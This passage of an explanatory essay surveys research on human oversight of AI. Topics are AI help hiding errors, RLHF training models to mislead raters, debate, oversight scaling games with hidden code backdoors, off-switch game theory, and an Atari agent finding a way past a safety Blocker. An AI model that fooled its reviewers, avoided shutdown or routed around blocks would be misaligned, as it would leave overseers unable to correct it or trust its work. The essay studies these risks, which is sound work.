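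Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human review of this kind of work is incoherent as a safeguard. Their example is policing in Britain. An older, narrow tool might report how closely two faces match. The officer then adds something the tool lacks, such as the knowledge that the suspect was in custody that night, rather than repeating the comparison. A general-purpose language model that summarises intelligence or assesses a risk does the officer's analysis itself. To find an error in it, the officer must already know the right analysis, in which case the system wasn't needed, or work it out independently, which is the work the system was supposed to save. On this argument, a police force must give up some of the time saved or some of the human checking.

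The argument comes from a preprint without experiments of its own, and it is stronger for some errors than for others. Suppose a detective receives a short summary of 50 witness statements totalling 500 pages. The summary makes 20 claims, each with a page reference. The detective can read those 20 pages instead of all 500 and find any claim that the cited page does not support. But if the summary leaves out the one witness who saw a second car, only someone who reads the statements will notice. The dilemma therefore applies mainly to omissions and to the overall weighing of evidence, which may matter most in an investigation.

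A force that produces 2,000 such summaries a year could also have detectives rewrite a sample of 100 from scratch. If one summary in ten has a serious omission, they should find about ten in the sample, which is enough to show that the system has a problem. This would help the force decide whether to keep using the system, but it would do little for individual suspects, because the other 190 or so faulty summaries would remain undiscovered. Relins and Birks want this sort of evidence before deployment, and recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until they have it. They also warn that results for one task are a poor guide to the next, and that an updated model may behave differently, so forces would have to keep sampling for as long as they used the system.

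### Where people are right and the AI is wrong

Most answers lie somewhere between a formal proof and a policy analysis, and for these researchers can measure how often people can correct an AI system. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items with known answers. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, so the participants were not specialists. The tasks included deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, and whether statements about various cultures were true. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

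The human answers were right on 62.5 per cent of items and those of Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 65.3 per cent. The overlap between them matters more than these totals, and the published figures make it possible to fill in the whole table:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

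On 12.7 per cent of all items, people were right and the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 65.3 per cent, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent. A useful human check depends on this complementarity, and there is a good deal of it. There would be more if the errors were unrelated, because both would then have been wrong on about 13 per cent of items instead of 22. People and the AI therefore tend to get the same questions wrong.

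People were more useful partners than a second AI system. Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini resembled each other more than either resembled people's errors. In seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. People added far less in Anthropic's test with planted commands, perhaps because those testers were trying to program, whereas these participants only had to judge.

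People and AI also erred in different directions. For one type of household task, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe requests that people refused, while people accepted only one that Sonnet refused. When a robot might start a fire, wrongly refusing a request is better than wrongly accepting one.

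The figure of 12.7 per cent comes from tasks that Shi and colleagues chose because AI still made many mistakes on them, so it does not apply to AI work in general. They dropped several safety tests because models already scored above 95 per cent. If an AI system were right 95 per cent of the time and people still had the right answer on 36.7 per cent of its errors, as they did in this study, always choosing correctly between the AI's answer and the person's would add only 1.8 percentage points. People may also do worse on the errors of better systems, since the remaining mistakes could be the hardest to see.

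### How help from AI hid the AI's errors

To improve on these results, Shi and colleagues tried two ways of having AI help the people. In one, Sonnet supplied up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each and without marking its preferred answer. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

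Sonnet's suggestions hardly changed people's overall accuracy, which fell from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. People improved by 7.3 percentage points on the items that Sonnet answered correctly on its own, but their accuracy on the items it got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The share of all items on which people could have corrected Sonnet therefore dropped from 12.7 to about 7 per cent. Gemini's subdivided questions raised overall accuracy to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would have missed the loss of corrections in both cases.

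Offering several answers did little to help people reject a wrong one, although that was its purpose. In the deception task, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time. They did not know the ranking, so they can't have been deferring to it. More likely, Sonnet wrote a better case for the answer it ranked first.

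In one item, for example, a user asked an AI assistant which statement about eating disorders fitted "my demographic trend". The assistant replied that the user was statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumes that the user is male. When asked about the user's gender, it claimed to have no information. Without help, three people all correctly judged this deceptive. With help, they read Sonnet's explanation that the assistant was being truthful about what it knew, alongside a weaker case that it was deceptive, and two of the three now said it was not deceptive.

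The subdivided questions failed in another way. In the cultural task, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing their own. In another task, people had to choose the better of two replies to a worried writer. Gemini generated a question about which reply was more empathetic, answered it, and continued with further questions until its choice looked like the result of careful reasoning. All three people followed that choice, which counted as wrong only because the original user had preferred the other reply.

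The loss also affected the task closest to a safety check, recognising unsafe plans for the household robot. People recognised 89.7 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's help.

These comparisons may not measure the effect of the help alone. Different people took part under each condition, and the records don't establish that the researchers assigned them at random. The assistants also had no search engine, while the models answering alone could use one on the factual questions. Sonnet's help lowered accuracy on one set of these questions by 26 percentage points, and an assistant that could search might have lowered it less. But the result was the same with two models and two designs, and it fits the medical experiments on automation bias, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of this study.

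### Choosing between two answers

The other way to use the disagreement is to collect a human answer and an AI answer separately and then choose one. Shi and colleagues tested many automatic methods for choosing. Some compared the human's confidence with the AI's, some deferred to people when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and others used past results to predict which answer would be right.

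It is hard to tell which side is right. Exactly one side was right on 28.2 per cent of items (the AI on 15.5 per cent and the other side on 12.7 per cent). Always believing the AI picks the right side in 55 per cent of these cases, so a method that picks correctly less often does worse than always believing the AI. The manager in the chess simulations had the same problem, and it was about as difficult here. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and source of answers, the best method for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than using the better of the two sources. Even this comparison favours the methods, because the researchers picked the best one for each combination after seeing the results.

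Confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For people, the same measure based on agreement among the three judges gave 64 per cent. The worst cases are those in which the AI is consistently wrong. In 39 cases involving unsafe household tasks, people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times it was asked, so a method based on consistency kept Sonnet's answer. Other methods hardly chose between human and AI answers at all. One selected Gemini's answer every time and missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

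A few combinations helped. On the items set aside for testing, choosing whichever of Sonnet and the unaided people was more consistent raised accuracy from 67.0 to 67.9 per cent. The gain is probably real, but a perfect choice between the two would have reached 79.1 per cent. As in the meta-analyses of people working with AI, combining two partners with different strengths did not beat the better one by much.

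The two approaches can also interfere with each other. In one item, an AI trading agent told its manager about an insider tip, and the dataset classed the message as not deceptive. Sonnet disagreed, but with so little confidence that a selection method would have passed the item to people. The three people who judged it without help all answered correctly, while the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions all sided with Sonnet, although less confidently than the first group. A company that shows its reviewers the AI's view before asking for theirs may therefore lose their independent opinion.

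### Training on approval

In the cases so far, the AI systems had no particular reason to mislead the people judging them. Training can change that, as Mitchell and colleagues warned about coding agents. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that people approve 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 65 per cent. If the model improves until 60 per cent of its answers are right, approval rises to 70 per cent. If it instead learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 60 per cent of them, approval rises to 75 per cent. Because the training depends only on approval, it would reward the second change more, even though the share of approved answers that are right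 would fall from 69 to 60 per cent.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to win human approval on two tasks, answering questions about long texts and writing programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and 18 points for the programs. Some answers cited invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some programs passed the tests people ran but failed on other inputs.

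The models are now old, and developers have since added other kinds of training, such as rewards for programs that pass extensive automatic tests. The judges might also have caught more with more time. But the experiment measured an effect that had been only a theoretical worry. Yudkowsky had pointed out two years earlier that human raters make predictable errors, so a system that learns perfectly what they reward will learn to exploit those errors. This can happen even if the system doesn't want to deceive anyone.

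A reviewer who expects the system to be right is especially easy to convince. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew, roughly as most users do, that the AI was usually but not always correct. In their first experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions after talking to GPT-4, which was right on 75 per cent of them. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Reading both arguments could still be worthwhile for a safety check if missing an error does more harm than rejecting a good answer.

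In the second experiment, people researched GPT-4's longer answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The guidance GPT-4 gave half of them on how to check its claims did not help overall. An employer who tells staff to "verify everything" may therefore make them more confident without reducing errors. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might give better guidance, or more convincing arguments for its wrong answers.

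Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a well-known 2022 experiment in which people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. They found that participants often did worse on factual questions when they continued the conversation beyond one exchange, though these may have been the harder questions. Participants seem to have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusted the model otherwise. This strategy works well as long as people can answer some questions the model can't, but it doesn't require skill at spotting bad arguments, and its benefit shrinks as models can answer more questions.

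More recent research on persuasion adds to the concern. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems had become more persuasive than champion debaters, and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Reviewing work is different from being asked for a donation, because a trained reviewer can demand sources and take a day to think. Persuasive systems can also argue for the truth. But AI can now make either side sound convincing, so a reviewer cannot safely rely mainly on how convincing an analysis sounds.

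### Debate and AI critics

Researchers in scalable oversight try to solve these problems by using AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei put forward one of the main proposals, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Its proponents hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that honest arguments win in the long run.

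Debate could help a judge assess the road-charging analysis. One system claims that the analysis is sound. The other replies that it leaves out a study from a similar city where the charge failed, and cites the page. The judge could never have searched the whole literature for omissions, but can read one page and ask the first system to respond. If the first system objects that the other city had no buses, the judge can look up whether that is true. Debate therefore partly answers Relins and Birks, because the reviewer no longer has to redo the analysis to find its errors.

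An AI critic works similarly but with only one side. A model lists the flaws it finds in an answer for the person judging it. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, did this for computer code. In Shi and colleagues' summary, individual people did better with the critic than without it, but no better than the critic alone. A critic also reports flaws that do not exist, and a person who can't judge the code may find it hard to tell these from real ones.

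The best-known results for debate with human judges come from questions about long stories that only the debaters could read, though they could quote passages to the judges. When Julian Michael and colleagues tested this with human debaters in 2023, judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help. Recchia and colleagues note that when Khan's judges had only a single adviser, a more capable model led them to agree with it more and be right less often, so having an opposing debater seems to matter.

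These results show that debate can help a judge who lacks information, but whether it helps a judge who lacks ability is less certain. Anyone can understand a quotation that settles a question about a story, but a dispute about an engineering design may depend on a step that only an engineer can assess. Shi and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. An error can also be spread so thinly over a long argument that no single step looks wrong. Yudkowsky warns that sufficiently capable systems could cooperate against the judge, for example by agreeing to share the benefits if a bad design gets through. That would defeat any method that relies on one system to expose another.

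A more modest approach is to withhold the AI's conclusion. Shi and colleagues describe research by Rishub Jain and colleagues in which people checking facts relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence it had found without its verdict. They used their own judgement without having to spend time searching. The AI could still influence them by choosing which evidence to show, so this does not solve the problem of omissions. The approach works best when the evidence is short and understandable, which makes it similar to asking for proofs that people can check.

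### A wider gap between judge and system

Where these methods worked, the systems were all not far beyond their judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to estimate what happens as the gap widens. They had language models of different strengths play games in which one side oversees the other, which tries to evade it. In one game, the stronger model hides a backdoor in code and the weaker one has to find it. From the results, they estimated how much each side's performance depends on its general ability, measured on the Elo scale used for chess.

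They then calculated how well oversight would work across a gap of 400 points, which is wide in chess. They assumed that people would use a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it helps check the next.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding the secret opponent in a group) | 13.5% |
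| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further for larger gaps. Debate does much better than the other methods, which gives its proponents some support, but a safeguard that fails about half the time could not justify the strong claim that no harm gets through. Risks also accumulate along a chain of overseers. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all ten succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. Using fewer steps leaves fewer chances to fail but widens the gap each step has to bridge.

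The overseers in these games were language models, so the percentages don't predict how well human judges would do. The games are also simpler than real oversight, and a better method could change the numbers considerably. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that a method that works today will keep working. A developer can respond by testing the method again with each stronger model, using errors planted by people who know the right answers, and by asking for work in a form that is easy to check. Lean proofs and thorough software tests make checking easy however capable the system becomes, provided that people have correctly specified what they want. Nobody has yet found an equivalent for policy analyses.

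## The off-switch game and the value of a fallible human check

How reliable a reviewer must be depends on how much harm the machine's mistakes would do, and a small game-theory model makes this trade-off exact. The model also addresses whether a capable machine would let a person stop it at all. That question matters little for today's medical software but could matter a great deal for more capable systems.

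### The game

The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A machine can't achieve its goal once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

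In their game, the machine is considering a single action. Its goal is to benefit a person, but it doesn't know exactly what that person wants, so it is unsure of the action's value to them, U, which may be negative. It has three options:

- act immediately, bypassing the off switch, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

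Suppose the person knows U and always chooses correctly. They allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same must be true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the expected value, given the machine's beliefs. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose an action has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −40. Acting is worth 9 − 4 = 5 on average. Waiting is worth 9 on average, because the person stops the action whenever it would be harmful, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone even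 though it is fairly confident.

This works only because the person's choice depends on U. If the person pressed the switch at random, their choice would give the machine no information about U. The machine must also be uncertain whether the action is good. If it is sure that the action is good, it gains nothing by asking, and it loses something if the person might wrongly refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

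Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the available evidence. Any more uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### A person who makes mistakes

Now let the person err with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The action is bad with probability q. It brings a gain G if it is good and a loss L if it is bad. The two options are then worth

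acting = (1 − q)G − qL

waiting = (1 − q)(1 − e)G − qeL

Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is better than acting when

qL(1 − e) > (1 − q)eG

The left side is the loss that the person prevents, and the right side is the gain that the person's wrong refusals throw away.

If G and L are equal, the condition reduces to e < q. A machine that is wrong 5 per cent of the time benefits from waiting only if the person is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. With G and L both 1, acting is worth 0.90 on average, and waiting for a person who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 0.85. The medical experiments showed a similar loss when the AI was better than the person.

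The result is very different if a mistake would be disastrous. Let G be 1, L 1,000, q 0.001 and e 0.2, so that the person errs 200 times as often as the machine. The person prevents an average loss of 0.8 and forgoes an average gain of about 0.2, so the check is worth keeping. Acting without the check is worth −0.001 on average and waiting for it is worth about 0.6, so the machine is worth using only with the person's help.

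The person also has to be reliable enough to make waiting better than switching the machine off, which requires (1 − q)(1 − e)G > qeL. The table gives the highest error rate at which waiting is still the best of the three options.

| Chance that the action is bad | Gain 1, loss 1 | Gain 1, loss 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | Just under 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 1% |

When the stakes are equal, the person has to improve as fast as the machine, which soon becomes impossible. When the possible loss is 1,000, the limit is strict at first, because a machine that is wrong 5 per cent of the time is better left off unless its reviewer is excellent. As the machine improves, almost any reviewer who is right more than half the time becomes useful, and the limit tightens again only later. Growing capability therefore weakens the case for routine checks much more than the case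 for checking rare decisions with very large possible losses. The case for checking those rare decisions also weakens if the machine keeps improving while the stakes stay the same. If people respond by entrusting the machine with decisions that could lose 100,000, the limit in the last row returns to about 50 per cent.

Real reviewers seldom make both kinds of error equally often. If a reviewer stops a share d of the bad actions and refuses a share f of the good ones, using the reviewer is better than acting without a check when qLd > (1 − q)fG, where q is the share of actions that are bad, L is the loss from a bad action and G is the gain from a good one. For example, a reviewer might stop only 14 per cent of bad actions, about the rate among Anthropic's testers, and refuse 3 per cent of good ones. If one action in 1,000 is bad, this reviewer is worth having as long as the loss from a bad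 action is more than about 210 times the gain from a good one, even though 86 per cent of the bad actions still get through.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. In their formula, the probability that the person allows the action is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 1, the person wrongly allows an action worth −1 about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth −5 less than 1 per cent of the time. This is optimistic for a reviewer who has to notice the danger first, as Anthropic's testers had to. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, also considered the original assumptions about beliefs and errors unrealistic. They worked out what the machine would do for any pattern of either, and found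 that its choice depends on only five statistics.

The original game also assumes that asking carries no penalty. When the possible gain and loss are equal, even a small penalty can cancel the benefit of asking. If the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the person 2 per cent, asking is worth 0.93 instead of 0.90, so a penalty of 0.03 per question removes the advantage. In the case with a possible loss of 1,000, asking would still be worthwhile with a penalty of 0.5. Newer models include such penalties. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the machine incurs a penalty for asking and the person incurs one for looking, so a question that the person approves without looking is a pure loss. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice over many steps, and the machine learns from rewards when to ask and when to act alone.

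*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) identifies another favourable assumption, that the game lasts for one round. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, and corrigibility means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Over many rounds, a machine that lets someone switch it off also gives up everything it could have learned and done later. If the person might press the switch by mistake, that loss gives the machine a further reason to avoid the switch.

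### When the machine's estimates are wrong

In all these calculations, q is the machine's own estimate. Suppose an action gains 1 if it is good and loses 100 if it is bad, and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. If the true chance of a bad outcome is 1 per cent, asking the person gains about 0.79 on average, while acting without asking loses 0.01. But a machine that estimates the chance at 0.01 per cent will act without asking, because it expects to lose more from the person's wrong refusals than the correct ones would prevent. An overconfident machine therefore skips the check in the cases where the check would have corrected its overconfidence. The argument also assumes that the machine and the person have the same goal, whereas a machine whose goal is to maximise a company's sales would treat a customer's refusal as an obstacle.

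*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that has to learn a person's preferences from their orders. Each time the person gives an order, the robot estimates what they care about, then either follows the order or does what it thinks they would prefer. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows an order, and the "autonomy advantage" is the extra value it produces compared with a robot that always obeys.

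If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot has a positive autonomy advantage, which it can gain only by sometimes disobeying. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. The less rational the person was, the greater the eventual advantage, but the robot took longer to reach it because poor orders are poor evidence of what someone wants.

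The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has three power settings and its model includes only how clean the floor gets. Its owner orders the middle setting because the highest would wake the baby. In the robot's model, the highest setting is best if the owner likes clean floors and the lowest if the owner dislikes them, so the middle one is never best. The robot will ignore the order however often the owner repeats it. In the simulations, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but still had an advantage.

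Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys, for example, the first ten orders, then checks how often its own model would have led it to obey if each had been the first order it received. If it would not nearly always have obeyed, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

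*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming mistake can remove a machine's incentive to obey. In its example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The two values are equally likely, and the machine is uncertain which is correct. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has put a plus where there should be a minus, so the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. The faulty machine is still uncertain, but both values exceed 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. In 5 per cent of all cases, the machine is faulty and the true value is −50. These cases alone lower the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the machine can gain in all the others.

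An off switch doesn't help if a faulty machine can choose whether to respond to it, because the machine expects to do more good by carrying on. If programmers hard-code it to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it does anything else. That yields a value of 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine may find a way to avoid situations in which the switch works. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't solve this, since a large reward leads even a working machine to shut down for no reason. If the reward only makes up for what the machine expects to lose, even a small benefit from avoiding the switch can lead the machine to avoid it.

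Carey wanted a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could verify, and which would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. Freedman and Gleave reply that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, though they agree that some are more fragile than others. That is fair, but a safeguard should not depend on the parts whose faults it is meant to guard against. Mistakes in modelling people also seem hard to avoid. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that inferences about people's preferences can be highly sensitive to plausible errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour.

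Researchers at MIRI raised a related objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Once the machine has learned all it can, it has no reason to ask the person, even if its conclusion is wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post explaining the dispute, describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

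### When the machine knows something the person does not

The original game gives the person all the relevant information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep a rational person and a shared goal. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether the code for the job is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

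| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the person can't tell which type of code it has. The person's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person still agrees only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The machine bypasses the person half the time in the best arrangement, even though both want the same thing and act rationally.

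This depends on legacy code doing little harm when it runs on the wrong version. If that mistake also carried a penalty of 5, the machine would never act on its own. Its best plan would be to discard legacy code and ask about modern code, for an average of 1.25.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can decide alone without any loss. When neither side does, the effects of information are hard to predict, and better information for the reviewer can lead to fewer reviews. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the machine always asks. If the person knows the full number, the average result improves from 1 to 1.33, but the machine asks about only one of the two types of code.

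If the machine could tell the person everything it knows, the case for always asking would hold again. That may be possible for a single fact about a program, but a person can't take in everything behind an analysis of thousands of documents. Allowing only short messages can even make the machine ask less often. These results come from constructed examples, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

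Russell defends the general approach by arguing that a machine which aims to satisfy human preferences, and knows it is unsure of them, will ask permission and let people switch it off when that serves them. Improving such a machine should then improve the outcome. On this view, the machine in the file example does not fail when it bypasses the person, since the person gets more of what they want. But Russell and his co-authors also note that the payoff in their model may not capture everything people want. Someone may want the final say over their own files even if this sometimes leads to a worse result.

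The defence is sound if the machine has the right goal and a reasonable estimate of its own uncertainty. People want an off switch largely because they can't be sure of either. The off-switch game gives a good reason to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, but people still need a switch that works when the machine's goal or its estimate of its uncertainty is wrong.

### Blocking a learning agent's actions

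Another approach is to give the machine no choice about whether a person checks its actions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this in *Trial without Error* (2017) with agents learning to play Atari games. Such agents learn by trial and error, so they normally have to cause a disaster before they learn to avoid it. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty. A program called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the next 12 to 24 hours.

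The researchers decided what counted as a catastrophe:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without any oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalizing catastrophes without blocking them reduced the number but never eliminated them. In Pong, the agent seemed to forget how bad the forbidden area was and had to enter it again to relearn this. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one trained to seek out catastrophes.

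Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain by dying at the right moment. It could then replay part of the first level, where it scored more easily than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably been trained on too few examples like this to block it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training data and trained the Blocker again, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20 but did not eliminate them. The agent had found this way around the Blocker by trying many things at random and repeating those that earned points.

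Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human work the method needs:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong, the human's watching time was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only about one in every 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days of continuous watching. For a game in which disasters happen in many different rooms, the researchers estimated at least a year. Training the safeguard takes more human time as the agent becomes safer, because the safeguard needs examples of behaviour that has become rare. The researchers suggested using agents that look for catastrophes early on, or calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar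 territory. The second idea works only if the software that triggers the call never misses a new danger.

These conditions favoured a human check. Two of the researchers watched the agents themselves, the game paused for them, and they could avert each catastrophe at the last moment without being good at the game. Later work sometimes cites the result without mentioning its limits. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes the method as able to train agents without a single catastrophe, which was true of Pong and Space Invaders but not of Road Runner.

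Researchers have since used human intervention mainly to teach robots. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), some methods let the supervisor decide when to take over, while others request help when a situation looks new or risky. Some treat the timing of an intervention as a sign that the robot has made a mistake, so the supervisor's correction can be useful even if it isn't very good. Most still depend on a person to watch, choose the moment and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second AI agent, which learns alongside the robot and also decides when to return control. The person can still take over in an emergency, but if the second agent misses it, the person has to notice it.

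## Whether humans and far more capable AI would stay mutually useful

Many people expect humans and AI to stay on good terms because each will keep needing the other. Licklider, however, expected people and computers to think together only for an interim period. Those who hope for lasting mutualism, in which both sides stay better off than they would be alone, think the partnership will hold even when AI is better than people at every task. They disagree about whether people's work, their control over AI, the law, or attachments between particular people and AI systems will sustain it.

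### Why people might stay needed

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may one day do everything better than any person, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. He bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever gives up the least by doing it. Suppose a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in that hour and could earn much less in another job. Having the doctor see the patient while the AI does the engineering produces $2,200, compared with $1,000 plus the doctor's small earnings elsewhere if the AI sees the patient.

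Smith thinks the argument still holds if computing gets cheaper, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for it. But the argument requires that AI be limited by something people do not also need. Computing power meets this condition, but energy does not. If the owners of AI could keep turning more energy into computing power, they might outbid people for fuel and even food. Similarly, horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but they took up urban land and human time that had become more valuable for other purposes.

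Smith thinks the difficulty of making chips may prevent this, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. If it doesn't, he expects governments to step in. In a 2026 repost, Smith stressed that he had called well-paid jobs possible, not certain, and argued for laws to stop data centres from using too much energy and land. His hope depends partly on governments still being able to restrain the owners of AI.

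*Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that comparative advantage does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. In Smith's example, the doctor adds at most $200, no matter how much the AI's owner makes from the engineering. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, argues that the theory's simplifying assumptions fail when conditions differ too much from those economists developed it for.

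In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects people to find new things to do and want. He also thinks they have a lasting advantage over AI because they care about other people. Patients, for example, might prefer a human nurse even if a robot were more skilled. This could keep people employed by one another, but it would not make an AI system need them.

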